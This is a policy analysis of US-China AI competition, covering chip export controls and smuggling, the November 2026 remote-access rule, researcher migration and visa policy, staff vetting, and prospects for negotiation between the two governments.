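The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It issued the first broad set on October 7, 2022, covering advanced AI chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, weaker versions for Chinese customers. BIS extended the controls to those chips a year later, and Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20.

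Chinese companies could also buy advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The industry was unsure whether this requirement still applied, so BIS confirmed it in May 2026.

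In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, one of the parts that AI chips need most. This memory is a stack of chips that feeds data to the processor very quickly, and Chinese firms cannot yet make it in large quantities. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) explains that BIS began to require a licence for any stack that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also expanded American jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

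Policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on China. Until then, applications to export Nvidia's H200 there, a much stronger chip than the H20, had faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. It caps the volume sent to China at 50% of American sales and requires checks on the customer.

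Supporters of strict controls think reopening H200 sales was a mistake, because advanced chips are the one thing Chinese labs lack. In Anthropic's second scenario, looser controls on American chips are one of the causes of the outcome.

### Smuggling and rented chips

A large amount of restricted hardware has reached China illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the smuggled Nvidia chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The Horinger campus, one of China's largest AI sites, has at most 286 megawatts for AI, so on a rough comparison the smuggled chips draw more than five times as much power.

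Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Different recording methods make this gap less suspicious. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The prices are stronger evidence, because the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The 1.5-gigawatt total also draws on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check it fully.

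Court cases and press reports also suggest that chips are being diverted to China. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reported deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

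Smuggling on this scale shows that enforcement has been weak, but the controls still make chips scarce. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million in November 2026. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get the same computing power some other way.

Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them because it was legal. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. That advice came well before anyone trained large language models. By 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, according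 to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted first, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, regardless of location, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

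| Situation | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Sending advanced chips to China | Yes, as before |
| Selling them to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | Yes, since 2023 |
| Supplying a foreign data centre that will rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Yes, new |
| Continuing to rent out large amounts under an arrangement older than the rule | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |
| Renting out compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops | No |
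| Sending chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, new |
| The same, for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | No, if the parties meet reporting requirements |
| A Chinese company using its own data centre in the United States from abroad | No |

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the rules' measure of computing speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading model of 2023, or less than 1% of a 100,000-chip training cluster. The limit therefore covers projects far below the frontier. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. The limit also applies if a data centre buys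 chips for another purpose and later rents them to a Chinese company.

Under the rule, BIS will decide each licence application on its merits rather than impose a ban, so the effect depends heavily on how many licences it grants. The legal position is also unsettled. BIS issued the rule without first inviting comments and will accept them until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster regards some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (2026), although BIS has to enforce it.

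The rule has two notable gaps. It covers exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Because the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, a Chinese company could perhaps also rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators. That would work poorly for training a frontier model, which needs closely connected chips, but it could work for running one.

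Suppliers and data-centre owners reacted quickly to the rule. Nvidia had already told cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese, according to Downing. After the rule, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told South-East Asian customers that they could not ship servers already on order, and some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business and expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run their finished models overseas.

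It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models, because labs probably did most of the training for this winter's releases before the rule. A wider capability gap in the second half of 2027 would be better evidence that the rule works.

A rule now addresses the main loophole, so additional staff and money would probably do the most good in enforcement. That work includes finding out who uses a cluster in Johor, and whether the tenant has a Chinese parent behind two holding companies. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, but these companies lose a sale when they find a problem. Tracing smuggled servers takes the same kind of patient work, and the $11 billion in the trade figures suggests that nobody is doing enough of it.

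### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the controls may help the United States for a few years but strengthen China's chip industry. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to settle for Huawei's. Once they cannot buy Nvidia's, Huawei gains customers, money and engineers who write software for its chips. Chan thinks this has already begun.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was determined to make its own chips anyway. Beijing launched the Made in China 2025 plan and a large state fund for chipmaking years before the controls. Anthropic also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imported American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, selling chips to China would not delay Chinese chipmaking much.

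The objection is stronger against a chip ban alone than against one paired with a ban on chipmaking equipment. A chip ban gives Huawei more customers, so by itself it might well backfire, but an equipment ban limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. With both in place, Huawei seems to have more orders than it can fill. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

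Huawei's chip shortage weakens the case for selling H200s to China. As long as Huawei sells every chip it makes, an imported American chip mostly adds to China's total compute rather than displacing a Chinese chip. It might also free a Huawei chip for export, which is how Chinese hardware spreads abroad in Anthropic's second scenario.

Equipment controls may not hold indefinitely. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot buy them. In 2022 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made 7-nanometre chips on older machines by building up each pattern in several exposures, which experts had thought impossible. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly has a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine and hoped to use it for volume production by 2027. Harithas warns that China may not follow the American path. China became a leader in electric cars without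 mastering petrol engines, and it could try new materials or chips modelled on the brain. He thinks the United States might not learn of a breakthrough until a year or two after it happened.

On present evidence, the controls have probably made Beijing try harder to build its own chip industry but slowed its progress. Somala and Bye doubt that Huawei will catch up by 2030, so the controls look worthwhile to anyone who thinks the next four years matter most. They look more doubtful over 15 years, because China would eventually have an industry that American rules could not restrict.

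### Efficiency, revenue and allies

Scarcity may also push Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods. CSIS considers this an obvious strategy for China, because methods that need much less compute would make chip controls matter less. Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs are innovating but says their gains have not made up for the shortage. American labs can adopt any method Chinese labs publish and run it on more chips. An efficient method therefore helps China catch up only if it stays secret or works badly at larger scale.

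Controls cost American companies money. Nvidia loses Chinese sales, which help pay for its next chips. How much it loses depends on whether it can sell the same chips elsewhere. When other customers want everything Nvidia can make, a chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer, possibly an American lab. If demand elsewhere fell, Nvidia's losses would rise sharply, and pressure to loosen the controls would probably grow. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia, who have fewer alternatives, are likely to bear much of the $12.58 billion disruption to cloud business.

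The AI Diffusion Rule failed partly because allied governments objected to being sorted into tiers. The new rule names only five countries, but it treats those countries' companies worse than American companies operating there. A data centre in Singapore with an American parent can import chips without the new licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

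Malaysia has the most to lose, since it has attracted many data centres that serve Chinese customers. In *US takes aim at South-East Asian data centres*, a Korean news report, Park (2026) writes that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned sites across the region. In response, the Malaysian government is considering a law to monitor data centres and the use of advanced chips, which is roughly what Washington wants. American officials need such cooperation to inspect foreign data centres.

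Cooperation on chipmaking equipment matters even more. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines China needs most, and Anthropic's plan for a longer lead relies on stopping China from buying and maintaining them. If the United States uses up goodwill in a dispute over rented chips, it may have less influence with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

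## The case for competing through talent

Chip controls limit the computing power available to Chinese researchers, whereas advocates of talent policy would put more effort into competing for the researchers themselves. They argue that stealing a method gives a lab one improvement, while hiring the person who devised it may lead to others, so the country where the best researchers want to work will probably stay ahead.

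### Why guarding secrets may not be enough

The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an essay by Stanford students, argues that Chinese labs became able to do more than copy between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 Chinese universities mostly adapted American inventions for local use, and American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one at ICLR, one of the three leading AI conferences. By 2025 the two countries had almost the same number. If so, there is less reason to guard American secrets above all else.

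Papers are an imperfect measure of which country leads, because the top American labs keep much of their best work private. But the case for competing through talent holds even if China doesn't lead. Once Chinese researchers make even some of the important discoveries themselves, the United States can't rely on secrecy alone and also has to make more discoveries of its own.

The students also think much of a researcher's skill is hard to write down, such as knowing which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea. Many leading Chinese researchers learned this during doctorates at American universities, or at Microsoft's research lab in China, and took it to Chinese companies.

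The essay's best example of what such skill is worth is Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, who left Google in 2021. Google later paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back, although it already owned most of Shazeer's research. (The deal also included a licence to the technology of Shazeer's start-up, so the price overstates the value of one person.)

### Where leading researchers work

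Most of the evidence on where researchers go comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. Analysts look up where each author earned an undergraduate degree, which is a rough guide to nationality, and where the author works now. The Paulson Institute did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist applied the same method to the 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers.

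Carnegie China, a think tank, also studied the 2025 conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the think tank traced more than 10,000 authors using the career histories they had entered on the conference's submission site. Where the studies differ, the table gives a range.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 32–34% |
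| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 37–41% |
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | 50–57% |
| Took a first degree in China and stayed (share of those with such a degree) | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Returned to China after a graduate degree abroad (share of Chinese authors with such a degree) | 12% | – | 28% |

These figures probably overstate the shift, although its direction is fairly certain. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, as The Economist points out, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. Google employed more of these authors than any other institution in 2022, and Peking University does now, but some of that change may be because Google's researchers publish less. The size of the shift is also uncertain because Carnegie China's sample covers only about two-fifths of the conference's 25,677 authors,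 and people who keep a full career history online may differ from those who don't.

Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the Paulson Institute's sample of 675 authors from 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were then working or studying at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79% and 92%.

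That result and the 28% return rate in the table describe different groups, so they don't necessarily conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already working or studying in the United States in 2019. The Economist counted everyone at the 2025 conference who had gone abroad for a graduate degree, including people who studied in Britain or Singapore and people who went home as soon as they graduated. The 2025 sample may also miss Chinese researchers who now work at secretive American labs, which would make returning look more common than it is.

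The number of people who leave can also be a poor measure of the damage. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, went back to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Two of the other returnees took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country, which is broadly true of DeepSeek but not of Moonshot.

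American labs still depend heavily on Chinese researchers. About 35% of the authors at American institutions in The Economist's sample had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. The share at a frontier lab may be lower. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing or design, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. But half the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" came from China, according to a leaked staff list.

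### Who built DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-studied case of a Chinese lab that relied mainly on people trained at home. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people credited on the company's first five research papers. They found past and present affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. More than half of these (111) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

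In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published an update covering seven papers and 356 people, and the proportions had barely changed. Of 271 researchers with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70% had ended up in China.

Zegart and Johnston's data cannot support their conclusion that the United States trains such people and fails to keep them, because their sample includes only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who joined OpenAI and stayed there would not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang were better able to measure how many stay, because they started with people in the United States and followed them wherever they went.

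The data also seem to confuse some researchers with others. Many Chinese researchers share names, and a catalogue can merge two people with the same name into one record. The American institutions in the study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, where language-model developers are unlikely to have worked. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which does not fit his career at Zhejiang University and a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

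Such errors mostly add false foreign ties, so the true share of purely Chinese careers is probably above 55%. They also weaken the study's finding that the researchers with American ties were the most cited, since a merged record combines two people's citations. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China.

A Chinese company could therefore assemble a team close to the frontier with little help from American universities. Keeping Chinese students out of the United States would not have slowed that team, and the Hoover Institution warns that such restrictions could lead China to train its own researchers faster. A more welcoming policy might have attracted some of the 111, though nobody knows how many wanted to leave.

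### American visas and Chinese offers

The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. American companies usually bring in skilled foreigners on H-1B visas, which allow temporary work. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $103,265 for each application under the programme's annual cap (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). The department expects 85,000 such applications and $8.8 billion in revenue a year, according to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency. Courts had struck down earlier attempts to charge $100,000.

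Smith (2026) reported in *Proposed $103,265 H-1B Is Changing Talent Acquisition Strategy* that employers were already rethinking their recruitment, although the H-1B fee was still only a proposal on September 28. Universities and some non-profit and government research bodies would not pay the fee, because they are exempt from the H-1B cap. The fee would therefore apply when a researcher leaves a university for a company, as many of the people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample did.

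A leading lab could easily afford the fee for a researcher it wanted, but a start-up with ten employees might not be able to. Exempting AI researchers would cost the government little. Even 2,000 exemptions a year would give up only about $207 million, and the government does not yet collect the fee.

Applicants for an F-1 visa, the usual visa for foreign students, have to show that they intend to go home after their studies. This rule has existed for decades, yet Sheehan and Zhuang report that around 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates have historically stayed for the long term. That is evidence against the Stanford Review's claim that the rule sends researchers trained in America straight to its competitors. Uncertainty about visas may do more harm than the rule. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long delays in renewing visas and repeated talk of a complete ban, so some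 could not be sure of finishing their degrees.

A green card, which gives permanent residence, would remove most of that uncertainty. But American law limits people born in any one country to about 7% of employment-based green cards each year, so Chinese-born researchers can spend years on temporary visas waiting for one.

Beijing is trying to attract and keep scientific talent. Over two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Qiming Plan, a state recruitment programme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research money and help with housing. Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to keep them.

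These offers have attracted few foreigners. In 2025, there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every researcher in China who had moved the other way. China's gains come mainly from Chinese graduates who stay at home or return. The young researchers The Economist interviewed said they did so for good jobs, interesting work and nearby family. Some still thought the United States was the better place for research and complained of long hours at Chinese companies.

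The United States can recruit from a much wider pool. In Carnegie China's data, Europe kept 60% of the leading researchers it produced, while the United States kept 89%. An American lab worried about Chinese espionage could hire more Europeans and Indians, although these hires could not quickly replace a third of the field.

Visa limits, security reviews and scrutiny of travel are making it harder for ordinary researchers to move between the United States and China. In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at a Singapore research institute, expects well-connected researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers do so less. Li worries most that tacit knowledge would stop moving between the two countries. This would have some benefit for Washington, because less know-how would reach China, but American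 researchers would also learn less about how Chinese labs work.

### Vetting staff without driving them away

Security specialists, including RAND's experts, have good reasons to worry about staff. One person with broad access can give away the work of hundreds. Beijing could also pressure a loyal employee whose parents live in China. A rule against hiring anyone from China would be simple to apply and would stop some spies whom a background check would miss.

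Jürgen Wastl makes a more moderate case for checks in Nextgov's *China’s AI surge exposes America’s blind spot*. Wastl argues that federal agencies often cannot tell whom they are funding, what declared or hidden affiliations those researchers have, or whether they have ties to foreign recruitment programmes. Wastl wants agencies to map research networks and look for such ties, and rejects the idea that America must choose between open collaboration and isolation. The proposal suits the business of Wastl's employer, Digital Science, which sells research data, but it is much narrower than excluding people by nationality.

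Broad exclusion would seriously damage the United States. It could remove about a third of the leading researchers at American institutions, if The Economist's sample is a fair guide. Many would probably go to Chinese labs and take what they know with them, so the exclusion would itself cause a large leak. Most of that leak would be legal, because researchers keep their skills and experience when they change jobs.

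America has made this kind of mistake before. In 1950 it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist sympathies. Qian went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. Few researchers are as important as Qian was, but a policy that drives out hundreds of people would do more harm than good if even a few of them were.

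Measures well short of a ban can also deter people. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, had added to the fear.

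Toner proposes that labs vet individuals without regard to nationality. A lab would identify people who should not have access to its most sensitive secrets and monitor those who do. State employment law may discourage such intensive vetting and monitoring, so Toner asks Congress to consider removing the legal barriers. She wants "a scalpel", not a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She cites two papers on the contribution of foreign staff, Zwetsloot's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (CSIS, 2021) and *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Institute for Progress, 2025), by Oschinski and colleagues. Both titles reflect the case for treating immigration as part of technology policy.

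How a lab treats the people its vetting flags matters as much as the vetting itself. Suppose a lab employs 500 Chinese-born researchers, two of whom work for Chinese intelligence. Dismissing everyone would remove the two spies and 498 honest researchers. A vetting process that caught both spies but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 27 people, 25 of them innocent. If the lab dismissed all 27, it would lose 25 good researchers and frighten the rest, but if it moved them to less sensitive work while it investigated, most of the harm would be temporary.

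Even real vetting would miss some spies, so a lab would still need to limit which employees can see its most valuable secrets. These limits also help recruitment, because the lab can hire more freely for work that doesn't involve those secrets.

The conflict between security and foreign talent is hardest to avoid at the highest level on RAND's security scale, which includes security clearances. The government normally grants clearances only to citizens, so applying that level to a whole lab would exclude most of its foreign researchers, even if Congress did not intend that. Applying it to only a few projects would exclude far fewer, though slow clearances could still keep good people idle. Toner asks the Justice Department to prevent such delays for lab employees who need government information about threats.

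Toner's approach looks clearly better than exclusion on this evidence, but it depends on competent vetting, and nobody has published figures on how well the labs' current checks work. A lab that cannot vet its staff properly should restrict access to its most valuable secrets before it restricts whom it hires.

### What the policy gains, and how soon

Talent policy helps the United States whether Chinese labs mostly copy or mostly invent. If they mostly invent, every able researcher who chooses America adds to American progress and is unavailable to a Chinese team. If they mostly copy, every researcher who stays in America is one fewer person who could take know-how to China, which network security cannot prevent.

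Recruiting talent does more to extend the American lead if Chinese labs make their own discoveries than if they depend on American ones. Suppose better recruitment makes American research 10% faster. If Chinese labs work independently, the United States gains 1.2 months on them every year. If they depend on American discoveries and get each one after three months, the lead stays at about three months however fast the Americans work. In that case, recruiting more talent would have little effect on the lead without better security, although the country would still benefit from the faster progress.

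Retaining researchers who are already in America would enlarge the workforce only slowly. Ten departures to China among 100 Chinese-educated researchers over six years is about 1.7% a year. Chinese-educated researchers make up roughly 35% of the leading researchers at American institutions, so preventing all of these departures would add only about 0.6% a year to that workforce. The best reason to work on retention is that someone who leaves might start an important Chinese AI company, as Yang Zhilin did with Moonshot AI.

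The United States could gain more by attracting new people. Half the authors in The Economist's 2025 sample had a Chinese first degree, and 68% of those stayed in China. If only a third had stayed, as in 2019, about one in six of all the authors would have been working abroad instead of in China. A better American policy could have achieved at most that much, because China trained many more researchers over those six years, and foreign universities and companies would not have had places for all of them.

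New arrivals take years to make much difference. A doctoral student who comes to the United States in autumn 2027 will typically finish in 2032 or 2033. Investment in schools, which Sheehan and Zhuang recommend, as do Zegart and Johnston, takes even longer, since a 15-year-old in 2026 would finish a doctorate around 2038. By then AI systems may do much of the research themselves.

Some measures work faster. A company can hire an experienced researcher from abroad within months if the visa allows it, and a quick green card could persuade someone who finishes a doctorate next spring to stay. University research could also become more productive without new recruits. The Stanford Review cites accounts that Chinese universities and companies share research and infrastructure closely, while doctoral students at Stanford often write their own versions of the same software tools.

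These faster measures require little money and few of the investigators whom lab security and export controls both need. But they require political capital, because Congress sets the green-card limits and immigration is among the most divisive subjects in American politics. The administration could drop the H-1B fee or exempt researchers from it without Congress.

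## The case for negotiating with China

Supporters of negotiation doubt that the United States can stay far enough ahead for its lead to matter much. If Chinese labs can reach the frontier by themselves, guarding American know-how delays their development of a dangerous capability by some months. Once both countries have it, safety depends on how each handles such systems, and the United States can influence how China does so mainly by agreement.

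Hacking is the nearest example. Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that American models such as Mythos have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models will probably soon do the same. Banks can use the months until then to fix their software, but if a Chinese lab then publishes its model's weights, criminals will be able to find such flaws too.

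This reasoning is stronger against secrecy than against chip controls, which could keep a Chinese lab about a year behind even if it makes all its own discoveries. Supporters of negotiation therefore also have to show that many chips get past the controls, or that a year's lead is worth less than it seems.

### Graylin's argument

Alvin Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. His Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes the idea that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage. He sees AI as a series of advances that rivals can reproduce, with no finish line. An earlier American technological lead, the nuclear monopoly, lasted only four years.

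Graylin puts the capability gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while Washington was tightening chip controls. Four to eight months is a better estimate. The narrowing also doesn't prove that the controls failed, since Chinese labs were smuggling and renting chips and might have caught up sooner without controls. Graylin concedes that restrictions on chipmaking have had some near-term effect and that Chinese alternatives are one to two generations behind.

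The essay's military argument is more persuasive. An army has to test a model, certify it and train people to use it. Graylin says American accreditation for national-security work can take over 12 months, and cites reports that US forces planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model. If such delays are typical, a lead of four to eight months disappears before most of the armed forces can use it. The argument is weaker for intelligence agencies, which could probably use a new hacking tool much sooner. Any government can also shorten its procedures in an emergency.

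Graylin also thinks Washington has misunderstood the incentives by treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He prefers to model it as a stag hunt, in which two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and each eat for a month. A hunter who goes after a hare alone eats for a week, and one who hunts the stag alone goes hungry.

Suppose one hunter thinks the other will join the stag hunt with probability *p*. Hunting the stag then yields an average of 4*p* weeks of food, while hunting the hare yields one week, so the stag is the better choice when *p* is above 25%. Talking beforehand can raise *p* above 25%. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, talking achieves nothing because competing gives each side a better result however likely the other is to cooperate.

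In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing alone while China collects hares by using cheaper AI in its economy. The analogy doesn't quite fit, since an American company might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. It works better if the stag is avoiding a catastrophe when superintelligence arrives, because one careless country could cause one.

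For national security, Graylin accepts that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a more accurate model and recommends tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Graylin overstates the case by calling this mathematically optimal, because the best strategy depends on how the opponent plays. Tit-for-tat also requires each government to see what the other has done, which is easy with a published model but very hard with a secret training run.

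Graylin would narrow export controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction and open channels with Beijing on AI safety. Graylin would keep some controls because they could still gain time in a war.

### What an agreement could cover

Misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists is the most promising subject for negotiation. As Graylin says, states have to fear retaliation if they use AI for an attack, but hackers and terrorists mostly don't, and they threaten both countries.

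Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would start with how to test models for extreme risks. American and Chinese specialists could compare how they run red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not let them share the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialised biology that goes into some models. These limits are sensible because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains some of the instructions for making one.

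The two countries could also warn each other about AI incidents. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives examples such as an autonomous system that malfunctions, stolen model weights that spread worldwide, and a hijacked AI system that attacks power or water networks in several countries. If such an attack came from servers in China, American officials would urgently need to know whether Beijing had ordered it. The two governments already have a hotline and a defence telephone link, but Logogram finds that they lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience.

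Limits on dangerous models would be much harder to agree on. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments discuss how fast to develop the most capable systems. A narrower deal would ban companies from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger. That ban would mostly restrict Chinese companies, which release the best open models, so Beijing would presumably want something in return.

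Some critics of chip controls want AI developers to release their models' weights. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review whose author has also written with Graylin, proposes moving the whole industry towards open weights so that neither country has to guess what the other has built. This would reduce suspicion between the governments, but it would also give the models to the criminals both governments want to keep them from, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

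The two countries disagree most about distillation. Xiao Qian, who helps run an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes distillation in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* as a common technique of uncertain legal status that American companies have used on one another. Xiao argues that Washington has turned an intellectual property dispute into a national security one, and that a few American companies now decide who gets advanced AI. Xiao expects the resulting restrictions to speed up Chinese innovation, and thinks they make talks on military AI and infrastructure both harder and more urgent.

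Xiao's essay asks for a balance between security and openness, but it proposes no terms and does not address the fraudulent accounts that American labs complain about most. In one possible bargain, Beijing would punish companies that open such accounts, and American labs would sell Chinese customers access to their models on clear conditions. The labs could check part of this themselves, because the models run on servers they control.

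### What the talks have produced

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, and the meeting achieved little.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides planned to set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The Heritage Foundation's later list of the summit's key results (2026) included trade boards, aircraft and farm purchases, and a phrase about "constructive strategic stability," but no AI protocol. The two governments' summaries differed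 on commercial details, geopolitics and rare earths, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

In July, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), which includes both the United States and China, adopted a statement on AI at a meeting in Chengdu. Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) describes work on computing infrastructure, traditional industries and small businesses, but does not mention distillation. In April, the State Department had told its posts around the world to raise complaints about distillation with foreign governments.

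The firmest result came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announced an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list says AI. None of the eight items on the Chinese list covers distillation or limits on models.

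Even the agreed part lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

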